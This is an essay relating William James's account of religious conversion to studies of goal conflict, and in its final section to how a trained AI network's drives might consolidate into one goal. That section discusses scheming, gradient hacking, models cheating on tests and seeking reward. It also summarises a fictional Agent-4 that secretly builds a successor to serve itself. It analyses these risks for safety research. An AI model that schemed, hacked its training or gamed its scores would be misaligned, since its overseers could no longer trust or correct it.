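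This is not a contradiction, because a trait describes how a person tends to go about things, whatever those things are. A sociable, disorganised salesman who converts may become a sociable, disorganised missionary. He has a new centre in James's sense, because he now lives for something else, but he would fill in a Big Five questionnaire much as he did before. Finding no change in traits is therefore not evidence against James. Likewise, a convert who becomes more agreeable has not necessarily become more unified.

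Paloutzian and colleagues found the pattern in both sudden and gradual conversions, and in conversions to both old and new religions. They also warned that in most of the studies they reviewed, researchers had questioned people only once, after the conversion. The larger effects might therefore partly reflect what converts find easiest to revise in memory, since it is easier to reinterpret what one's life used to mean than to misremember how talkative one used to be.

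Halama and Lačná's *Personality change following religious conversion* (2011) checked converts' memories against those of people who knew them. Sixty Slovak converts rated their personality, self-esteem and sense of meaning, both at the time of the study and as they remembered them from before conversion. For each convert, someone who had known the person well throughout also gave both sets of ratings. By their own ratings, the converts had become less neurotic, more agreeable, more conscientious and more extraverted, with higher self-esteem and a much stronger sense of meaning.

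Asking acquaintances gives some protection against converts' wishful thinking, but acquaintances also rely on memory and may have heard the convert's story many times. Halama and Lačná found that the changes perceived by both converts and acquaintances were related to how religious the person reporting them was, which they took as a sign of recall bias. They also measured meaning and self-esteem but not unity, which is different from both.

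*Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used 11 rounds of a Dutch survey instead of relying on converts' memories. Of the roughly 20,000 adults surveyed, 181 became Christians during the study. Around the time of conversion, they became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable, whereas the Slovak converts remembered improving on all three. Conversion made no detectable difference to the Dutch converts' well-being.

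The two studies differ in whom they counted as converts as well as in method. Halama and Lačná's participants described themselves as converts, while Bleidorn and colleagues studied institutional conversion, which is a change in religious affiliation. People may join a church for many reasons, including marriage. In the Dutch survey, converts attended services and prayed more often as their conversion approached, but their belief in God did not grow. Perhaps many of them had joined for company. James might have said that they had believed all along, but that their belief had come to motivate them more.

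Researchers across the field have trouble studying the kind of convert James wrote about without relying on memory, because they usually have to find people who say they have already changed. Avoiding memory means following thousands of people over time, and in such large surveys the easiest sign of conversion to detect is a change of affiliation. These surveys therefore probably include many people who changed little besides their affiliation, which would dilute any effect of a deeper change.

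Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues (2020) also studied personality before and after conversion, using a large survey in New Zealand, in *Religion and the Development of Character*. Like Bleidorn and colleagues, they studied traits, and we cannot tell from traits alone whether people became more unified.

Hui and colleagues found no changes in traits unique to converts, but they did find changes in mood and values. Anxiety and stress fell more among converts than in matched groups of people who remained non-believers or remained Christians throughout the study. Converts also came to value tradition and kindness to others more, and their interest in achievement fell more than in either comparison group. To the researchers' surprise, converts valued conformity less. Hui and colleagues suggest that becoming a Christian in a secular society means going against the majority, at least at first.

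These changes in values are the closest the Hong Kong study comes to James's idea of a new centre. Someone who used to care equally about getting ahead and helping others, but now cares mainly about helping others, may have lost a source of conflict. Hui and colleagues did not ask how far people's aims conflicted, though, and group averages cannot show whether this happened. The averages would be the same if the converts whose ambition faded had never felt torn about it, while the most divided converts stayed as ambitious as before.

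The evidence on people who leave religion is even thinner. James thought that losing one's faith could unify a person as much as finding it. The 450 people in the Dutch survey who left Christianity became slightly less agreeable, conscientious and open on average, but their well-being did not change. *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion* uses two decades of data from Germany and the United States, and follows 502 people from about eight years before they reported whether they had left the religion they grew up in to about eight years after. It covers well-being, personality traits and many religious attitudes, but its abstract does not list conflict between aims as an outcome.

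### Before and after a religious camp

Religious camps let researchers question young people shortly before many of them change. Schnitker, Felke and colleagues' *Longitudinal study of religious and spiritual transformation in adolescents* (2014) followed teenagers from before a Christian summer camp until a year after it. The study draws on James's idea of a movement from disintegration to wholeness. Hui and colleagues report that teenagers who recommitted themselves to God later had higher life satisfaction, self-esteem and vitality, and that spiritual change also predicted more patience, gratitude and responsibility. Recommitment deepens an existing faith, so these teenagers resemble Zinnbauer and Pargament's gradual group more than that study's converts. The reported benefits also concern well-being and virtue, which may accompany unity but are not measures of it.

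A 1981 thesis by Mark Whitehead came closer to measuring unity itself. Whitehead gave 138 adolescents a questionnaire on the way to one of two weekend ski camps and a nearly identical one on the way home. One evening at each camp, speakers appealed to them to convert or to recommit themselves. The questionnaires measured how far they had progressed through the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson's stages of development, including industry (a sense of being competent rather than inferior) and identity (a settled sense of who one is).

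The converts fared worse than the others, although Whitehead had expected them to improve more. Non-Christians who resisted the appeal came home feeling more competent and less inferior, while those who converted felt less competent and more inferior. Among those who were already Christians, the ones who did not recommit themselves gained a firmer sense of identity, and the ones who did lost some of theirs. Whitehead concluded that resisting an appeal to change initially strengthens a person's identity, while giving in initially fragments it.

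James's convert goes from feeling inferior to feeling superior, so a young person who converts on Saturday and feels more inferior on Sunday fits his account poorly. But a weekend is short, and a teenager who has just heard a sermon about sin may judge himself more harshly on any questionnaire. This response shift, again, could hide a real gain. Whitehead also did not choose at random who would resist, so the resisters may have been growing more sure of themselves anyway.

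Zinnbauer and Pargament's students were recalling changes from up to two years earlier, while Whitehead's were on the bus home. Both results could be right if people feel less coherent just after they change and more coherent once they have lived with the change. That would fit James's gradual converts better than his sudden ones, many of whom described peace within the hour. The growth in coherence among Zinnbauer and Pargament's students may also have been mainly an effect of memory, as they got used to describing themselves as people who had once been lost.

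## Whether a dominant goal brings a person's other goals into order

Studies of converts hardly ever measured conflict between people's aims. Robert Emmons, who had helped develop the matrix for measuring such conflict, later used it to ask whether people with religious goals have less conflict. This tests the other half of James's theory, that the aim that becomes a person's centre also organises the rest. Emmons drew on the theologian Paul Tillich, who described religion as an "ultimate concern" that makes all other concerns preliminary.

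Emmons (2007), in *Purposeful Action and the Striving for the Sacred*, counts a striving as spiritual if the person is trying to go beyond the self, to become part of something larger such as humanity or nature, or to deepen a relationship with a higher power. Examples are "to live my life at all times for God" and "to immerse myself in nature and be part of it". He uses "theistic" for strivings that explicitly mention God.

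Emmons measures how central spirituality is to a person by the share of their strivings that are spiritual. That share ranged from none to nearly half, depending on the sample, and was lowest among college men and highest among older churchgoing women. He calls it a rough index, and it can miss what James meant by a centre. A woman who lists "live my life at all times for God" and 14 ordinary strivings scores about 7%, even if everything she does serves the first one. A man scores 33% if five of his 15 strivings are religious duties, even if he would give up all five for a promotion at work.

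It also matters whether a goal is framed as reaching something or avoiding something. Emmons compares two people, C.S. and J.I., who have identical scores for how often they worship and pray and how important religion is to them. C.S. is trying to get closer to God, and thinks this helps his goals at work and in his family. J.I. is trying to avoid disappointing God and being punished for his sins. Emmons cites research by Ryan and Fiorito that links avoidant spiritual goals like J.I.'s with lower self-esteem, more negative moods and a less integrated identity. A person could therefore put religion at the centre of life and be less unified than someone who did not.

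### Less conflict, or more help

Emmons, Cheung and Tehrani (1998), in *Assessing Spirituality through Personal Goals*, found that people with a higher proportion of spiritual strivings had more positive moods and were more satisfied with their marriages and their lives. These links were stronger for women than for men. People also rated their spiritual strivings as more important than their other strivings and said they pursued them more for their own sake.

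Greater well-being does not show that a person's goals are in order. UC Davis' *Feeling the Spirit May Boost Your Well-Being, Shows Life Goals Study* describes related work by Emmons and Matthew Dank, who suggest several possible reasons for the link between spirituality and well-being. One is that a spiritual life is more coherent, which is close to James's view. They also mention greater self-respect and a feeling of spiritual support, which could make people happier without resolving any conflict between their goals.

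The matrix provides more direct evidence. Participants with theistic strivings reported less conflict and more integration among their goals, meaning that pursuing one goal did more to help them achieve others. No other kind of striving was associated with integration, even though strivings for close relationships and for the good of future generations were also associated with well-being. The link between theistic strivings and integration is therefore probably not just a by-product of being happy.

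*Striving for the Sacred* (Emmons, 2005) reports the same result but adds an exception. People who wanted to share their faith often found that this goal conflicted with their others. Emmons gives the direction of all these links but not their size. In his 2007 article, he also cites Zinnbauer and Pargament as finding that converts had a more unified sense of self than people whose faith grew gradually, but the two groups gained exactly the same amount on Zinnbauer and Pargament's own coherence scale.

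Chan and Kong (2022), in *Christian Faith Enhances Meaning in Life*, report the missing effect sizes. They surveyed 488 adults in Hong Kong, of whom 180 were Protestant, 19 Catholic and 289 not religious. Participants listed five long-term goals and five everyday strivings and marked the religious ones. They then chose the three most important from each list and rated how much these helped one another and how much they conflicted over strategy, time or material resources. Chan and Kong expected people with more religious goals to have less conflict between their goals. The table shows how the number of religious goals correlated with help and with conflict.

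| Goals compared | Correlation with mutual help | Correlation with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term goals with one another | .36 | .07 |
| Everyday strivings with one another | .31 | −.01 |
| Long-term goals with everyday strivings | .33 | .09 |

The number of religious goals accounts for about 10% to 13% of the differences in mutual help between goals, but less than 1% of those in conflict. The only statistically significant correlation with conflict is .09, which means that people with more religious goals had slightly more conflict, contrary to the original hypothesis. The best evidence for the original hypothesis is that the most spiritual Protestants had less conflict among their everyday strivings than other Protestants did.

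Chan and Kong suggest that everyone, religious or not, has the same limits on time and resources. This seems right, since an hour spent in church can't be spent at work, whatever a person believes. They also found that people whose goals helped one another felt that their lives had more meaning (correlations of .18 to .25), whereas conflict between goals had little relation to meaning. So a religious goal might make a person's life feel more coherent without much changing the conflicts between their goals.

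Even the result for mutual help may be weak evidence that religion organises a person's other goals. Religious goals resemble one another, so they are likely to help one another. Suppose a woman has six goals, three of them religious, which makes 15 pairs. She gives the three pairs of religious goals the top rating of 5 for mutual help, and the other 12 pairs a 2. Her average is (3 × 5 + 12 × 2)/15 = 2.6, compared with 2.0 for someone who has no religious goals and rates every pair 2. Her religious goals raise her average without giving any extra help to her goals for work or friendship. To test James's idea, researchers would have to leave out the pairs in which both goals are religious and see whether religious people still rate the remaining pairs higher than other people do.

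### Ordinary goals with a sacred purpose

A central aim could also organise other goals by giving them a new purpose. Emmons measures this by asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with six statements about each striving, such as "God is present in this striving". Some strivings score highly even though he would not have coded them as spiritual, including "not to dwell on my disability".

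In *A Higher Purpose*, Mahoney, Pargament and colleagues studied 150 adults aged 25 to 56. Most saw their ten main strivings as connected to God, and gave the highest ratings to religious goals, family relationships and helping others. According to Emmons, the participants put more time and energy into the strivings they saw as sacred, and found them more satisfying and meaningful than self-centred or material ones.

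A father who sees raising his children as God's work has integrated his goals in a very ordinary way, and he has a much easier time than Bunyan, who felt he had to choose between God and his family. But if most of a person's main goals are sacred, their sacredness doesn't help to rank them. When the father's church and his daughter both need him on the same evening, he may feel more torn than a man who sees church as a hobby.

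In *Sacred Changes*, Mahoney and Pargament (2004) define spiritual conversion as a change in a person's highest aim and in how the person pursues it. The sacred becomes the ultimate source of significance. Other strivings may still be very important, but they "cease to be the highest organizing principle of existence". Someone who adopts a spouse's religion only to improve the marriage is not a convert in this sense, because the marriage is still the highest aim.

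James never decided whether conversion subordinates the losing aims or abolishes them. Under this definition, it subordinates them, but the definition does not show that a new highest aim actually organises the others. Mahoney and Pargament think the effect depends on what was wrong before the conversion, and they describe two kinds of disorder.

Asa Candler Jr., a son of the founder of the Coca-Cola Company, was depressed and could not stop drinking. He heard a voice telling him to give up his self, and concluded that his own will had always been his central interest. Mahoney and Pargament describe an opposite case, drawn from feminist theology. A woman may have lived so much by other people's demands that she has hardly any aims of her own, and putting God at the centre gives her the confidence to refuse some of those demands. She might have more aims after her conversion than before. Mahoney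 and Pargament warn that Candler's kind of conversion could harm someone like her, because she already thinks too little of herself.

People can also change their highest aim without religion. The psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca interviewed people who had experienced "quantum change", their term for a sudden transformation in what a person thinks matters most in life. Mahoney and Pargament report that only about half of these people had been under significant stress beforehand, and that about a third had been praying just before the change.

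Most of the people interviewed had told nobody about the experience before then. They seem to have changed without telling the story to others, which is a problem for the view that converts stay unified by retelling it. However, people whose change had worn off may have been less willing to be interviewed. Also, a person who comes to value peace of mind above money may still have many other aims that conflict with one another.

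### Living by a philosophy

If religion brings order because people apply it to everything they do, a secular philosophy that people follow just as thoroughly should also bring order. James would have expected this, since he thought any strong ideal could unify a mind. *Achieving Harmony among Different Social Identities within the Self-Concept* (Turner-Zwinkels, Postmes and van Zomeren, 2015) tested a similar idea about social identities, such as being a Christian or being a woman.

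In a pilot study, 114 people on an American survey site rated five groups on how far each provides a philosophy for life in general, how far they themselves lived by that philosophy, and how well belonging to the group fitted with their other identities.

| Group | Rating as a philosophy for life | Correlation between living by it and fit with other identities |
|---|---|---|
| Christianity | High | .51 |
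| Nationality | Lower | .36 |
| Environmental groups | High | .31 |
| Healthy-living groups | High | .19 |
| Gender | Lowest | .07 |

Christianity and gender match the theory well, but nationality does not. Participants did not see nationality as much of a philosophy, yet living by it was associated with a better fit among a person's goals than living by environmental or healthy-living ideas was. Across all five groups, this link was stronger for the groups with a philosophy, but the difference only just passed a one-sided statistical test.

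Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues then ran three studies of women, comparing Christianity with gender. In the first, 134 students at Groningen in the Netherlands answered a questionnaire. The more these women lived by their religion, the better they thought it fitted with being a woman. The standardised effects, which can be read much like correlations, were .39 and .32 for religion and .16 and .20 for gender. The margins of error overlap, so this study alone does not show that religion has the stronger effect.

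In the second study, 181 women decided as fast as they could whether each of 90 traits described them. Those who lived more by their religion were quicker with traits on which their views of themselves, of Christians and of women all agreed, which suggests that the three views overlapped in their minds. But they were not reliably quicker with these traits than with traits on which only their views of themselves and of Christians agreed, so the evidence that their views of women were part of the overlap is weak.

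In the third study, 43 women wrote down words they associated with women and with Christians. Among the half who lived most by their religion, 19% of the words appeared on both lists, compared with 14% among the other half. "Strong" was on both lists in the first group but only on the list for women in the second.

Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues conclude that a person's identities fit together when the person applies a group's philosophy, and that religion by itself does not have this effect. It makes sense that faith would have little connection with the rest of a person's life if she acts as a Christian only in church. But these studies measured overlap between identities, not conflict between goals. A woman may think that Christians and women are both caring and still be torn between her career and what her church expects of a mother.

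### Three ways to get the same result

At least three things could explain why people with a religious centre might have better-ordered goals. The centre may bring the other goals into order, as James thought. People whose goals already fit together may find it easier to adopt such a centre. Or something else may cause both. Emmons and Chan and Kong measured people's goals and the relations between them at the same time, so their results fit all three.

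Two hypothetical cases illustrate the second explanation. A man whose wife, friends and employer all belong to the same church gives up little by putting God first, but a man who works on Sundays and whose friends despise religion would give up a great deal, and he may drop the idea after a few weeks. A survey would then find that religious people have less conflict, even though religion had not reduced anyone's conflict.

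Age could produce the same result under the third explanation. In Emmons's samples, older churchgoing women had the most spiritual strivings, and Riediger and Freund found that older people have less conflict between their goals. Suppose religion makes no difference to conflict, but young people average 10 on a conflict scale and old people average 6. Suppose also that 20 of 100 young people and 60 of 100 old people are religious. The religious people then average (20 × 10 + 60 × 6)/80 = 7, while the others average (80 × 10 + 40 × 6)/120, or about 8.7, only because more of the religious people are old.

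Personality might also contribute. Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues mention that devout people may have a greater need for structure and simplicity, which could lead them both to follow an all-embracing philosophy and to see their identities as fitting together. They doubt this explains their results, because they think the fit between identities depends on how people apply a philosophy and not on their temperament. But temperament could affect how people apply it.

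Measuring people before and after they change helps establish the order of events. In the summer-camp study by Schnitker and colleagues, 33% of the teenagers reported a religious transformation at the camp. Reporting one predicted later gains in well-being and virtue, but not in the sense of meaning and connection with the sacred, the outcome closest to having a new centre. That sense grew more in teenagers who took part in the activities of Young Life, the Christian youth organisation that ran the camp.

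This result favours steady participation over a single turning point, and suggests that a community may do some of the organising that James attributed to the new centre. A teenager who goes to a youth group every week has friends, adults and a timetable that all support the same aim. The result does not prove this, because the teenagers chose how much to take part, and those who already found the most meaning in religion may have gone most often.

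### When the central goal causes the conflict

A religious commitment can also create conflict within a person. The John Templeton Foundation's *The psychology of spiritual struggle* defines spiritual struggles as tension, conflict or strain over whatever people regard as sacred, including conflicts within the self. Psychologists have studied such conflicts extensively among lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer and intersex (LGBTQI) Christians, many of whom belong to churches that regard same-sex relationships as sinful.

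*Being Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual, Trans, Queer, or Intersex (LGBTQI) and Christian* (Rêgo-Moreira, Rocha-Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 psychological studies published between 2012 and 2022. Of these, 123 used theories that emphasise conflict or harm, including 81 that dealt with conflict between a person's identities. These figures show how psychologists approached the subject, not how many LGBTQI Christians feel such conflict. In several of the studies, some participants reported no conflict.

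According to cognitive dissonance theory, one of the theories in the review, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict, and the discomfort is greater when those beliefs matter more to them. A gay man who hardly cares about religion can ignore what his church teaches about him. If he becomes devout, the same teaching may trouble him every day. James expected a stronger centre to bring more peace, but in this case it would bring more distress, at least until the man changes something else.

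People respond to this conflict in ways that match the outcomes James left undecided. Some hide their sexuality at church, which is a form of compartmentalisation. Others give up their religious identity to keep their sexual one, and may grieve for it. This is dominance, but the religious aim loses. People who have left religion for this reason no longer list religious goals in the surveys, so the results omit their conflict and make religious goals look more harmonious than they were across everyone who has held them.

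Others achieve integration and come to see themselves as both LGBTQI and Christian. They may reinterpret the Bible or join a church that accepts them. Rêgo-Moreira and colleagues describe faith and sexual or gender identity as developing together, influenced by the people and institutions around the person. In James's account, the new centre organises a person's other aims. These Christians kept their faith at the centre, but had to change what it required of them before their other aims could fit with it.

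## How drives in a trained network could consolidate, and which parts of James's account carry over

Several AI researchers have described, mostly in essays and forum posts, how a network's heuristic drives might give way to one goal. They disagree about how likely this is, and on some accounts the drives would continue to share control.

### Drives that bargain

Shard theory began as a theory of people. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, when Turner was working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. Suppose a friend's smile activates the reward system in a man's brain. His brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough smiles, he has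 a friendship shard, which makes him more likely to see his friends when he has the chance.

Pope and Turner describe simultaneously active shards as bidding for plans. The man's friendship shard might favour a party on Saturday and his fitness shard a run, but football with friends could win more support than either plan. Both shards remain afterwards, and the next decision may go differently.

Reinforcement learning works on networks in a similar way, so a network might also acquire shards, which would be heuristic drives. *Shard Theory*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, suggests that shards in a large network could be intelligent enough for researchers to model them as negotiating with one another.

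*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which several goals could share control of an AI. In a weighted compromise, the AI balances them in every situation, like a person who pursues a career but gives 10% of his income to charity. In an if-else compromise, one goal controls behaviour in some circumstances and another controls it in the rest. Kokotajlo's example is a company that pursues profit but would switch to disaster relief if people around it were begging for help. It doesn't give to distant disasters or prepare for future ones, as it would if it balanced the two goals. An if-else compromise is compartmentalisation, like that of James's camping President.

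Kokotajlo and two colleagues guessed how likely each arrangement was to feature prominently in an imagined future AI. They gave if-else compromises 80%, 90% and 80%, and weighted compromises 40%, 90% and 80%. The figures can add up to more than 100% because an AI could have both. These are only guesses, but they come from people who worry a great deal about AI takeover and still expect a mixture of goals.

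### Values that become examples of a broader one

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) comes closer to James's account. Ngo defines value systematization as an agent learning to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to physics, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but ends up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

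Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity, which favours a single broad value, and "conservatism", which favours keeping the values one already has. Utilitarianism requires accepting some conclusions that most people find appalling, so he thinks it attracts people who care much more about simplicity. He also points out that people systematise little outside morality; hardly anyone, for example, tries to derive their taste in food from a principle.

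Ngo expects an AI to begin with values close to whatever earned reward in training, such as obedience, curiosity or appearing trustworthy. If it valued both emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy, it might systematise these into the goal of gaining influence over people. But an AI that valued obedience and human morality might adopt the goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, so the result need not be bad.

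This can weaken the old values. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only when it is useful, and starts lying whenever that is more useful. He thinks shard theorists overlook the possibility that bargaining between shards could leave some shards with almost no power.

He also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. An AI that had learned to value resources might then train only on tasks where money is the only resource, and end up valuing only money. The two processes could also work together. Suppose an AI has ten values and systematises nine of them into one. The AI could then become much simpler by losing the tenth. In James's terms, nine aims would have reached a kind of integration, while the tenth would have been eliminated.

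One reader of Ngo's post asked why a mind that cares about three things would replace them with a fourth. Even if the fourth explained the other three, the reader argued, it would only be a convenient shortcut, and the mind would keep checking it against the three it really cared about. Ngo replied that narrow values often don't determine what to do when they conflict. A man with one rule against lying and another against hurting people has no way to decide what to do when telling the truth would hurt someone, and a broader value gives him one.

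Another reader suggested that the man could add an exception for which rule wins in that kind of case. Expert chess players seem to learn this way, by refining their rules and adding exceptions. The objection is strong because the reader accepts that the conflict needs settling and denies only that this requires a broader value. Ngo himself calls the idea very speculative.

### Clean goals, messy goals and reflection

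Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two pictures of an AI that pursues goals. In the "clean" picture, the AI's goal is separate from its general ability to achieve goals, so changing the goal redirects the whole ability. In the "messy" picture, its apparent goals emerge from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, with no clear line between its aims and its skills. Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also find themselves taking a cookie from the jar without having decided to.

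Whether training produces an AI that reasons explicitly or one that relies on local heuristics may depend on the tasks. A trader who has learned the right rules of thumb for the bond market will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, but the same rules might fail him in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith thinks that a wide variety of environments favours explicit reasoning, while a narrow range of environments that demand speed favours local heuristics.

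Carlsmith also describes how a messy set of drives might become clean through reflection. Training a model to collect gold coins might at first give it only a muddle of habits and desires that favour getting coins, which is enough to score well. The model might later think about what it "really wants" and decide that it wants as many coins as possible for all time. Carlsmith presents this only as a possibility and gives several reasons to doubt it. Some people who do difficult intellectual work show little inclination to reflect in this way, and many who do reflect still choose to focus on the short term. He worries that people in AI safety who care about the very distant future assume too easily that any rational mind would come to care about it too.

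Carlsmith estimates the chance of scheming at about 25%, but only for a model that is already coherently goal-directed and understands its situation. His estimate therefore doesn't account for the chance that a model's drives never consolidate.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, gives a more detailed story. A fictional AI called Agent-4 emerges from training with drives to write code that works, spot problems quickly, gain knowledge and gain power. Some of these began as means to an end. For example, an earlier model gathered information to be more helpful, but working out that connection every time used computation, so training gradually removed the connection and left the drive. By this point, training has given the AI more final aims than it started with, the reverse of consolidation.

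A single goal appears only when Agent-4 designs its successor. Agent-4 has "a sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics" and cannot tell which of its preferences are its real goals and which are mere urges. It puts off most of these questions and builds Agent-5 around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. That goal would be useful whichever of Agent-4's drives turned out to matter, so Agent-4 can choose it without resolving the conflict between them. Agent-4 also deliberately engineers the goal into a different system.

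In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that he and his colleagues had given the particular goal in their scenario a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, because an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict.

### Two routes to a single goal

In these proposals, drives could consolidate in two ways. Training could change the network's weights until one goal governs its behaviour, or the model could reason about its own conflicting aims and decide what to do about them.

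Training changes a network's weights in small steps, so even if a network with one general goal would score higher, training can reach it only through small changes that improve the score. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny adjustment to the connections in his brain would turn him into someone devoted to the distant future. But Carlsmith does not rely much on this example, because people have also found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve in small steps, and a network has an enormous number of weights to adjust.

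He also describes an easier path. One drive among many, perhaps curiosity, starts to involve some long-term planning. If the planning raises the score a little, training slightly increases the share of the network used for it, which raises the score again. The drive could become dominant this way without a sudden redesign.

A model can reason its way from many aims to one in a single paragraph, without a path of small improvements, but making the conclusion last is harder. Ngo suggests that training could turn a model's thoughts about how to trade off its goals into habits stored in its weights. A model might reason about its values intending that training will preserve the result, which researchers call gradient hacking. Without further training, the conclusion lasts only as long as the text or notes in which the model recorded it, and the model could begin its next conversation with all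 its original aims.

### Rival aims

James's starting point, a divided self, is the part of his account that carries over best. A network trained on many kinds of task could easily have drives that favour different actions. If shard theory is right, the cause is partly the same, since people and networks both acquire tendencies that earned reward in particular contexts. The drives' aims may also resemble human ones. *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* argues that AIs have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early because they first train on a vast amount of human writing, and that this makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives.

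James also traced division to an inborn temperament, which has no obvious equivalent in a network. A network's rival drives come from what its developers chose to score. A company that rewards a model both for finishing tasks and for refusing harmful ones has made a conflict possible, whatever the network was like to begin with.

It is harder to show that a network has rival aims than that a person does. Augustine could describe his two wills, but researchers usually have to infer a network's drives from its behaviour. *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model* points out that models often cheat to get a high score and that people tend not to distinguish the cheating from the motive for it. The cheating could come from a coherent desire for reward, a long-term scheme, or a jumble of other motives, and the first two would be much more worrying than the third.

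### Pressure from conflict

James's divided people suffer from being divided. Alline, for example, lay awake after parties that his friends had enjoyed. Training does not respond to division itself, because it changes a network only where the network's behaviour affects its score. If two drives disagreed in every episode (one attempt at a task) but either choice earned the same reward, the disagreement would not cause training to change either drive.

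Suppose a software-writing network has one drive to pass tests and another to please human raters, and the two favour different actions in 2% of episodes. Each drive is right in half of these disagreements, and a wrong choice reduces reward by 0.5. If the network always chooses wrongly when the drives disagree, it loses an average of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 reward per episode.

| What the network does when the drives disagree | Average loss per episode |
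|---|---|
| Always makes the wrong choice | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| Always follows the drive to pass tests | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| Always follows the drive to please raters | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| Uses a rule that selects the right drive by context | 0 |
| Pursues one broader goal that always gives the right answer | 0 |

The context rule might be to trust the tests unless they contain an obvious mistake. This rule removes the whole loss and leaves both drives as strong as before, while letting one drive dominate removes only half of the loss. So in this example, training would favour compartmentalisation over dominance.

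A single broader goal scores only as well as the rule, so the scores do not favour it. *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*, a 2025 restatement of the problem, makes the same point about three predictions that researchers usually treat as rivals. The first is that AIs will pursue reward itself, the second is that they will have a collection of context-dependent patterns, and the third is that they will pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these could produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours.

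Discord between the drives could reduce reward by itself if it slowed the network down. Suppose the developers also score speed, and weighing the two drives lowers reward by 0.05 in each episode where they disagree. The average loss across all episodes is then 0.001, even if the network always decides correctly. But a quick rule for choosing between the drives by context would remove this loss too. Kokotajlo adds that training has a finite number of steps, so a conflict that seldom matters may still be there when training ends.

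He also lists what can happen when training rewards something that conflicts with an AI's goals, and finds the same possibilities in people and companies. The goals may change, or they may keep their names while their meaning shifts, as when "honest" comes to allow a convenient turn of phrase. An employee who believes in a cause may learn to keep his head down and not think about whether his work serves it. A young engineer who disapproves of the US military may come to think well of it after a defence contractor offers him a lucrative job. Finally, the goals may stay the same because training cannot reach anything better. Most of these outcomes reduce the conflict, or at least its effects, without leaving one goal in charge.

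People differ from networks here, but less than James's cases suggest, because people's conflicts often last too. But a painful conflict gives a person a motive to change even when he is doing well by everyone else's standards. If a network's drives conflict but it still gets a perfect score, training has nothing to correct.

A model that reasons about its own aims might have a different motive for combining them. Kokotajlo notes that an agent that pursues different goals at different times can often gain by merging them into a weighted compromise. He describes a person who thinks only about politics among activist friends and only about business at work. This person misses easy ways to help the political cause while at work, and never thinks to ask the activist friends what they think of an advertising campaign.

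For example, suppose a model cares only about speed when it writes code and only about clarity when it writes instructions. In a coding task, it could give up 1 point of speed to gain 10 points of clarity in the instructions. In an instruction-writing task, it could give up 1 point of clarity to gain 10 points of speed in the code. It refuses both trades because only one aim is active at a time. If it weighed both aims in every task, it would accept both trades and gain 9 points each of speed and clarity.

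This would be integration caused by a missed opportunity, and it would not require discord. But the argument works only if the aims already extend beyond their own contexts. A model that cares only about the speed of the code it is writing now has no reason to make that code slower so that other code can be faster. So the argument can explain how broad aims would combine, but not how narrow drives become broad.

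### The case for one general goal

The 2% example favours the context rule because the network sees the same kinds of situation repeatedly. The rule works by recognising the context, so it is much less useful in contexts the network has never seen. Suppose developers keep adding new kinds of task, as Kokotajlo expects, and the network has to fail 20 times to learn each new exception. A thousand new kinds of task would then mean 20,000 failures. A network with a suitable general goal could work out the right choice on its first attempt at each task.

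Conflict between drives does more damage in longer tasks. Suppose that at each step of a task there is a 2% chance that a rival drive takes over and ruins the work. A task of a few steps will usually succeed, but a task of 100 steps will succeed only about 13% of the time (0.98^100). As developers train models on tasks that last days or weeks, training should therefore act much more strongly against drives that interrupt one another.

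Limited capacity may also favour a single goal, since a long list of exceptions takes up room in the network. Ngo notes that training is already biased towards simple solutions and that developers often strengthen this bias because simpler solutions tend to work better on new tasks.

Each of these arguments has a weak point. The network could carry out long plans by following a rule to finish the current task before doing anything else, which would unify its behaviour within each task but not between tasks. On capacity, Ngo expects AIs to need simplicity less than people do, because brains are much more limited in space and data than artificial networks. He also doubts that simpler values make the whole system simpler, because a simple value such as maximising welfare may require very complicated strategies.

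The argument from new situations is the best of the three, but it most directly supports a general ability to reason about goals. Carlsmith observes that people can take an arbitrary task and work out how to do it. A builder can put up a school this year and a prison the next without having one building in mind that all his work serves. "Do whatever the client asks" is itself a general goal, but a network that consolidated around its equivalent would be much closer to what developers want than a schemer would.

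If training did favour one goal, that goal might be the score itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that this hypothesis is appealing because seeking reward is a simple goal that applies to every task, and because a model with this goal does not need to reason from a distant aim to the conclusion that it should do well now. Ngo objects that such a goal has no clear meaning once training stops and the model is no longer scored. He expects further systematization to push an AI towards goals that make sense in more situations.

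### The shift of centre

James thought that a convert might have had the decisive idea for years before it became "hot". Ngo describes a similar change in a network, where a model's picture of good behaviour could stay almost the same while good behaviour went from being an end in itself to being a means to some broader goal. The main difference is that other people might not see the change in a model. Foster's ruined young man came down from his hill and started shovelling coal, but a model whose centre had moved in this way might behave exactly as before until it had a chance to do something else.

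The cause also differs. James attributed the shift to emotional excitement, but in a network it would come from changes to the weights or from a line of reasoning, neither of which requires excitement.

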